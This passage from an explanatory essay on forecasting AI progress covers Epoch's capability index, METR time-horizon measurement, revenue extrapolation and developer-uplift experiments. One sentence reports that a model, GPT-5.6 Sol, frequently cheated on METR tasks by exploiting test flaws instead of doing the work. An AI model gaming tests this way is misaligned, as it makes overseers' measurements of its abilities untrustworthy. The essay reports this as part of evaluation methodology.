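The mapping is more useful for shorter extrapolations. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applied it to two models in spring 2026 and predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The longest task in METR's suite at the time was 30 hours, so METR could not have measured the second figure directly. A capability index can therefore help estimate time horizons that are too long to measure with existing tasks, provided that the relationship between the two holds.

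### The trend since 2024

Epoch AI keeps a continuously updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI has no maximum score and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The forecast for October 2028 is about 192 on this scale.

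According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. The new trend line also started almost five points above the old one, a one-off jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

Extending the current line gives a score of 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. The line is based on models released up to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. No model in Epoch's data beat that score in the next two months, and by mid-August the line was two points ahead of the best model. The best models had caught up by late October, when Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, ahead of two models on 166. The line was at 167 that week.

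Forecasters can also convert an index forecast back into a benchmark forecast, which solves the problem of the 119% score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same difficulty, 145.4, for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model at 170 on the index should therefore score over 99% on ARC-AGI and about 88% on WeirdML.

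The slopes also help explain why benchmarks last one to three years. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that takes 11 months for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML. At the old rate of 6 points a year, it would have taken over two years for ARC-AGI and almost six for WeirdML.

Forecasters can't be sure that progress sped up. Epoch AI dated an acceleration to April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, but this finding relies partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch calls very uncertain. The *Rosetta Stone* paper found a break in the same month, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards, just under the twofold change it had set as its test for an acceleration. That test is lenient, since it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations where progress was perfectly steady.

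Better support comes from Epoch AI's comparison of how well eight kinds of curve predicted held-out data. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and other models did best, and a single straight line did clearly worse. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the comparison is better evidence of whether progress accelerated than of how fast it is now. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a common measurement artifact could explain the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon.

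### The versions inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now use the method themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output, alongside lines of code changed and experiments.

Anthropic (2026) introduced its own version, AECI, in the system card (a report on abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, describes a dataset of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, combined with Epoch's public data. Few scores link the internal and public data, so AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Private tests are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't inspect them.

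Anthropic uses its index to look for acceleration. It fits one line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The slope increased with Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the size of the increase varied a great deal with the data and method, according to a passage of the card that andsoitis posted online. Anthropic attributed the increase to human research advances made without meaningful help from AI.

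By autumn, METR was estimating that progress had accelerated. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate from AECI and its view that AI probably drove much of the gain, though the evidence was not decisive. More broadly, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

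Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. The table compares the best models available at the start and end of each period.

| Points per year on the ECI | March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model from any company | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
| Best Anthropic model | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's models sped up nearly as much on public tests as on AECI, but the frontier as a whole sped up much less. Part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, since its best model was more than three points behind OpenAI's in October 2025 and it had the lead by June 2026. If the second period runs to late October, with the leaders at about 167, the ratios fall to roughly 1.1 and 1.5. These figures use only the endpoints, each uncertain by a few points, and leave out unreleased models. Even so, a forecaster who applied Anthropic's ratio to the whole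 industry would probably overestimate its speed.

### Running out of hard tests

Older models keep their places in the index when a test saturates, so Epoch AI's launch description of it as "saturation-proof" holds for comparisons between them. The description is less accurate at the frontier, where the index is only as good as the tests that are still difficult for the best models.

When a model is close to a perfect score on a benchmark, a small change in its score can imply a large change in capability. On ARC-AGI, going from 48% to 52% corresponds to less than one ECI point, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate, while going from 95% to 99% corresponds to eight points, or nearly seven months. If ARC-AGI were the only evidence, a few mislabeled questions could therefore move a leading model's estimated capability by half a year. Epoch guards against this by including a model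 only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. That still requires benchmarks hard enough for the leading models, and most of those in Anthropic's index were already below Mythos Preview's level in April.

The uncertainty has grown as frontier models have improved. Epoch AI's 90% interval was 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. For Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was 6.4 points wide, which is about five months of progress. The interval widened partly because of saturation, but also because Epoch measures every model relative to the two fixed at 130 and 150, and Fable 5 is well above both, while o1 falls between them.

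Adding very hard benchmarks helps, but not immediately. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new test, the scores show little except that the test is hard, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. The first models to do well on such a test could receive too much credit until more results arrive. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so old scores change too. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by late October Epoch had it at 166. A two-point change is small for a forecast several years ahead, but it is enough to reorder the leading models.

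### Training towards the tests

Developers know which tests people watch and can choose to focus on those. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate a model's score, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more aggressively. Epoch runs many of the tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which prevents companies from reporting only their best results but not from training on similar problems.

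Companies' models have different strengths, which a single overall score doesn't show. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. On Epoch's separate scales for mathematics and software, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 and 164. Astra led the overall index by two points, but it trailed Fable 5.1, which scored 167, by three points on software. Which model ranks first overall therefore depends partly on the mix of tests in the index.

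The bias affects forecasts mainly if it grows. If training on test-like problems adds five points to every new model's score, the trend keeps its slope, and a forecast whose threshold was set using recent models barely changes. If the boost grows by two points each year, underlying capability is rising by only 12 points a year while the index rises by 14. Over five years, the index would overstate progress by ten points, or about two doublings of the time horizon.

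The bias may have grown since 2024. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks with such answers are also cheap to run. The tests in an index therefore tend to cover the skills that the new training methods improve most. WeirdML, the one test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions, though WeirdML's short record makes the evidence suggestive at best.

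In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster predicting when AI can replace such employees therefore needs a threshold above today's best ECI scores, but it is hard to tell from the index how far above.

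## The case for extrapolating task length

A capability index can rank models, but a score of 170 means nothing outside the index. Like the index, the time horizon has no maximum, but it is measured in a familiar unit, the hours a skilled person needs for a task. Employers also measure work in hours and weeks, so people can at least debate whether an AI with a one-month horizon could replace a programmer.

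Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring, because it ties an ability score to something measured outside the test. Education researchers did much the same with the Lexile Framework, which places readers on a scale of text difficulty.

### How METR measures a time horizon

On January 29, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks behind most of its 2026 figures. It has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a machine-learning model. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program marks each result as a success or a failure.

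To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI. Around four people attempt a typical task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needed an hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid times, for example because too few people succeeded.

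Ignoring failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises the AIs' horizons by 28–47%, or roughly half a doubling. METR suspects an opposite error, because its contractors know nothing about a project when they start and so probably take longer than people who do that work every day. If these errors affect short and long tasks alike, they barely change the doubling time.

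A more serious possibility is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. Suppose the people who timed the 40-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks. Progress from a one-hour to a 40-hour horizon would really be 6.3 doublings instead of 5.3, and the true doubling time would be 16% shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

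To test a model, METR connects it to software that lets it use tools, fixes spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. The measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's frequent cheating (METR, 2026).

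METR then fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the AI's probability of success, α reflects the AI's ability, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve used for benchmarks, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. At p = 50% the left side is zero, which gives:

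50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

For an illustration, take an AI with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 32 hours | 8% |

This AI's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability therefore has to wait another 2.3 doublings, about eight months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The delay is the same at every threshold if all AIs share one value of β. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared value predicted results better than separate ones on 11 of 12 measures, which fits METR's observation that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

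METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. In the example above, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds.

An AI's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. Six runs on the same task therefore provide much less information than runs on six different tasks.

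The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the number of doublings per month, and its inverse is the doubling time. As with the capability index, the horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work on its own, a misreading METR often has to correct. AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side.

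Comparisons with jobs need similar care, because METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without an experienced employee's background knowledge. An AI with a one-week horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take such a person a week, provided that the task resembles METR's.

### From seven months to less than four

The original doubling time of seven months means that the horizon grows about 3.3-fold each year. METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but based this on only six models. Time Horizon 1.1 gave stronger evidence of a speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* reports new estimates that put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year. The task suite had also changed, which may explain some of the difference.

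The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base and couldn't keep doing so once it made up a sizable share of their compute. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The prediction may still prove right, because it also covered 2027.

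### How the suite ran out of tasks

Task length has no upper limit, but any actual set of tasks has a longest one. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

That was enough for only a few weeks. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 13 months of progress at the recent rate of growth. It extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it, because the suite had very few tasks that the model couldn't do.

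There is less evidence than the total of 228 tasks suggests. A task that a model solves 99% of the time provides little information about the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. By the standard formula for a logistic curve, about 25 such tasks provide as much information as one that the model solves half the time. For Opus 4.6, nearly all the useful tasks were among the longest.

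Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because METR had estimated, not measured, most of the human times for long tasks. But she thought the 14 successes were strong evidence of rapid progress, and they don't depend on fitting a curve.

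In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its task-length chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. However, it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

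Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recalls that many academics were shocked in 2024 by the $100,000 cost of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Timing people on long tasks could easily cost more. If METR wanted 100 new tasks of 40 hours each, with four attempts at each, it would need 16,000 hours of skilled work, or eight work years. At $100 an hour, that is $1.6 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. With horizons growing tenfold a year, an equivalent set one year later would take 80 work years.

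METR has partly got around this by testing new models on a handful of demanding tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five such tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the same contest and information from Anthropic. Such judgments help to rank models, but they aren't expressed in hours, so a forecaster can't plot them on a task-length trend.

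### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20 Kinniment and colleagues published a new set of estimates, which drew on more open-ended tasks as well as the longer ones.

According to Faisal, the update puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with the earlier ones. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to 40 hours by mid-August and 56 by early October. This is a weak check because the starting point is so uncertain that much faster or slower growth would also have fitted.

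Kinniment and colleagues also model METR's own capability index, the MCI. Researchers can use an index to compare AIs on tasks that nobody has timed, which becomes more useful as human baselines get more expensive.

The update also includes robustness checks, and ErnestScribbler published an outside check nine days later. METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time hardly changed. This is good for forecasting, though stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could still bias the slope.

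The results that least support short timelines came from tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*. In one, AIs designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, AIs rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

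Models have improved somewhat at test design. METR rated models as "clearly below the bar" a year ago and rates newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". None of the designs were useful, however, so METR may have set the bar below usefulness.

These tasks matter because METR chose them for their relevance to automating AI research. Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take months, so developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach models to choose well. METR built its original suite from tasks with automatic scoring, so the long record of time horizons doesn't cover choices of research direction.

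A forecaster predicting when AI could replace researchers therefore has a well-measured trend for one part of the job and very little to extrapolate for the rest. Two verbal ratings a year apart show improvement, but a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain hard to establish. OpenAI reported a related gap that week. Its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

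Judgment may not hold AI back for long. Models might be improving at it just as quickly from a lower starting point, and METR's results so far don't show whether the gap is constant or growing.

### Whether every doubling is the same step

METR's formula assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces:

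ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2(t))

The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. It can be nonlinear but never decreases, and it is the same for every AI. A more detailed version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, because two tasks of equal length can differ a lot, and allows for similarities between tasks from the same family.

The fitted curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For tasks of that length, the time a person takes barely helps to predict whether an AI will succeed. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases that would take 23 months each at METR's original rate.

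Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the curve was just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their model were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 at about four minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two approaches gave nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the correction hardly changes recent horizons.

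Another of the paper's results suggests that the flat stretch doesn't undermine the long-run trend, even though the best models passed through it. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's ability, α, rescaled to fit METR's chart. It matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line had in effect averaged over the flat part.

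METR's chart seems to work much like a capability index with an axis labeled in hours. The steady rise in ability supports its slope, but a threshold set in hours is only as accurate as the conversion from ability to task length. Outside software, that conversion can fail altogether. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how well AI does on them, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work.

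The data behind the curve only cover tasks of up to 30 hours, while forecasters often choose thresholds of a work month or a work year. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. The curve could be flatter or steeper somewhere beyond 30 hours, and checks that assume a straight line would not detect this.

The effect on a forecast could be large. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the current rate. If ability keeps growing at the same speed, those doublings would take 41 months if each requires twice as much added ability as the earlier ones did, and ten months if each requires half as much.

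Cotra argues that the curve could be flatter because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project can be divided, and one that takes years of work nearly always should be. If all large projects can be divided this way, AIs that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some managing and others carrying out the pieces. An 80-hour horizon is one doubling from a 40-hour horizon, although doing tasks reliably means succeeding more than 50% of the time.

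How precisely a task is specified may matter as much as its length. Cotra mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, and she guessed that the agents' horizon on such work was already over 100 hours.

Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will fully succeed. People on a long project benefit from an unwritten understanding of the whole, and splitting a six-month project into parts that strangers could complete might itself be a two-month task. Deciding how to split it also takes judgment, so the curve would be steeper if AIs' judgment remains weak.

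A METR staff member has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. A software project that takes one programmer a year would then count as much shorter, because a team could share the work, while a proof that takes a mathematician a year of thinking about a hard conjecture might still count as nearly a year.

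## The case for extrapolating revenue and speed-up at work

A forecaster who extrapolates test results has to guess how well they carry over to paid work. Forecasters can avoid that guess by extrapolating revenue or speed-up at work, because both reflect what happens when people use AI in their jobs, including the checking, correcting and waiting that a test leaves out.

Revenue is hard to game because customers won't keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. It is also easier to interpret than any score on a capability index, because it can be compared with the size of the economy. If AI could do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, its annual revenue should eventually be comparable with world output, which is about $100 trillion a year.

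### Extending revenue to the size of the economy

The revenue forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from $20 billion in late 2025 to $100 trillion around the end of 2031, is a 5,000-fold increase at 4.1-fold a year:

years = ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 ≈ 6.0

The forecast date depends much more on the growth rate than on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from $100 trillion to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only 1.6 years, to spring 2030. If revenue only doubled each year, it would not reach $100 trillion until 2038.

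One commenter on the post argued that revenue is harder to game than a benchmark and has a clearer threshold, and asked why the AI Futures Project trusted this method less than its own model. The group's forecasters replied that the forecast date depends on whose revenue is extrapolated, for example OpenAI's or the chipmaker Nvidia's. They also doubted that revenue growth would stay exponential. No company has kept growing until it matched the world economy, so a forecaster who relied on precedent alone would conclude that AGI never arrives. The group thought the threshold for time horizon was about as good as the one for revenue, and that both were hugely uncertain.

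Another commenter proposed using the expected slowdown in revenue growth as a test. Most companies have one successful product and don't greatly improve it repeatedly. If AI companies were still more than doubling their revenue each year at $100 billion, that would suggest that each generation of models was opening up new uses. This seems a better use of revenue than extrapolating it to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody has to know what level of revenue counts as AGI.

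Even that test needs care, because revenue is price times quantity, and prices can fall while AI becomes more useful. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) describes cost-conscious customers turning to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models. Revenue can also rise without better models. Readers of the AI Futures Project's 2026 updates pointed out that some of the year's sales came from trial projects and from deals that suppliers had helped to finance. GDP is also an imprecise comparison, because it counts only the value each business adds, whereas an AI company's revenue includes what it spends on chips and electricity.

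In August 2026 the group related revenue to capability instead of time, and found that the leading company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the ECI. With ECI scores rising about 15 points a year, that means tenfold annual growth, which Anthropic had achieved for several years. The group expected a slowdown and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. It acknowledged that the relationship leaves out other causes of growth, such as companies devoting more of their compute to serving customers.

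### How much revenue OpenAI has

Revenue seems like an easy thing to measure, but OpenAI's figures for 2026 show how much room there is for error.

The published figures are usually annualized revenue, or the "run rate". Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that this informal measure typically extends the revenue of a shorter period, such as a quarter, a month or even a day, to twelve months. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products. The number a forecaster would extrapolate is therefore already partly a forecast.

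For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, annualized revenue is far higher than actual revenue. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and that its annualized revenue was about $65 billion in July 2026. If revenue had grown at a steady twelvefold rate throughout 2025, annualized revenue at the end of December would have been 2.7 times the year's total, or about $12 billion. Nearly a factor of three in the fourteenfold difference between the two reported figures would then come from comparing different measures.

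In the same article, from late September, Mills reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later the figure was $50 billion, though OpenAI hadn't lost any customers. Mills explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the higher number came from information investors had received to help them compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

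Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so if the provider kept $20, OpenAI would record $80. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

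Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who estimated that switching to OpenAI's method would cut Anthropic's revenue figure by 6–10%. The adjustment to OpenAI's figure was much larger, at 29% of the higher number. Partner sales may be a bigger part of OpenAI's business, or the adjustment may have included something else.

Revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Forlini, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and around 20% below the company's internal expectations.

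The table shows what a forecaster would have concluded at each point. All three rows start from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, the figure given in Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026).

| Latest figure for OpenAI | Growth per year since end of 2025 | Date of reaching $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion, end of September | 4.9x | May 2031 |
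| $50 billion, end of September | 3.1x | June 2033 |
| $50 billion, end of November | 2.5x | February 2035 |

The accounting change moves the date by two years, and two flat months move it by almost two more years. The first row is a mistake because it compares a figure that includes partners' cuts with an earlier one that doesn't. A forecaster who added the same 40% to both figures would get growth of 3.1x again and a date only about four months earlier than the second row. Either accounting method works if the forecaster uses it throughout, but that is hard with leaked numbers.

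The flat autumn is also weak evidence about AI as a whole. Forlini attributes it partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and describes strong competition from Anthropic and Google. A single company's revenue depends on its market share, which can fall while the industry grows. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in April and overtook OpenAI's. It reached $65 billion in July, a growth rate of about 22-fold a year, which if extended would take Anthropic alone to $100 trillion around the end of 2028. So the choice of company and months can move the forecast date by more than six years. Total revenue across companies would be steadier, if someone first put all the figures on the same accounting basis. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November should help, since public companies have to report actual revenue.

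### Why forecasters subtract one from uplift

Uplift measures how much AI speeds up the people who build AI, so it is closer than revenue to the events many forecasters care about most. The AI Futures Project prefers uplift mainly because its threshold is less uncertain than the time horizon's.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, because this keeps past uplift above 1x, the level at which AI has no effect, when the trend is extended backwards. If uplift itself were 2x now and had doubled every five months, it would have been 1x five months ago and 0.5x ten months ago, which would mean that AI was making programmers half as fast. If uplift minus one had doubled every five months instead, it would have been 0.5 five months ago and 0.25 ten months ago, giving uplifts of 1.5x and 1.25x.

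In their simple model, Kokotajlo's inputs (2x now, a five-month doubling time and a threshold of 20x) lead to Automated Coder in May 2028 by this path:

| Date | Uplift minus one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20x |

A little algebra gives uplift minus one a concrete meaning. Suppose AI does a share f of the coding work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The work then takes 1 − f as long as before, so:

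uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

The second quantity, uplift minus one, equals the odds of f, the share of work that AI does. An uplift of 2x means AI does half the work, and 20x means it does 95%. If the odds grow exponentially, f follows the same S-shaped logistic curve as a benchmark score. The full AI Futures model also uses an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, but its curve reaches 100% while still rising, so uplift minus one grows faster than exponentially as Automated Coder gets close.

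A reader of the group's work objected that however much AI speeds up human programmers, the speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without them. The group replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up indicates how close it is to doing all of it. The disagreement is about the last few percent of the work. If AI did 95% of the work but could never do the other 5%, the formula would cap uplift at 20x, and a company without engineers still couldn't finish anything. The simple model assumes that AI won't get stuck in this way.

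### What experiments find

The model needs an estimate of today's uplift, and the best way to get one would be an experiment. METR (2026) has run two such experiments with experienced open-source developers. In each, the developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

In the first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR started the second in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both groups' intervals include zero effect. Taking 4% less time is a speed-up of 1/0.96, or 1.04x, and taking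 18% less is about 1.2x.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low because the people and tasks in the experiment differed systematically from those left out. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours.

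For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each. The true uplift is 100/74, or 1.35x. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the experiment, the measured uplift is 80/72, or 1.11x. Uplift minus one is then too low by a factor of three, which would delay the forecast by eight months at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

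Better statistics can make up for only part of the missing data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the results using assumptions that deliberately favored large speed-ups, and its overall estimate was still only about 20%. But METR has no data on the developers who stayed away, and they may be the heaviest users of AI. Developers who run several AI agents at once also can't easily say how long any one task took, because they work on something else while they wait. METR calls its results only very weak evidence about how much uplift has grown and is redesigning the study.

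### What people report

Surveys give much higher numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, and the geometric mean of their answers, which limits the influence of a few enormous ones, was 4x. Ryan Greenblatt also privately gave Kokotajlo an estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labor, which presumably implies a somewhat higher figure for coding. Kokotajlo's own estimate of 2x is a judgment that combines these sources, with METR's 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

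One reason to discount self-reports is that developers in METR's first experiment believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. On average, they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points.

People may also be answering a different question from the one the forecaster cares about. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median speed-up was 3x, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. The gap arises partly because people use AI for things they otherwise wouldn't have done. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours a week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If that is a tenth of the working week, the speed-up is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9x, even if the website adds almost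 nothing to the academic's research.

Value is harder to exaggerate in this way, though people can still misjudge it. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10x or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. The response rate to METR's emails was only about 2%, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

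Anthropic's surveys are smaller. METR counts fewer than 20 respondents in the surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 in the Slack poll published with Claude Mythos Preview. METR recommends that companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the engineers.

### How fast uplift is growing

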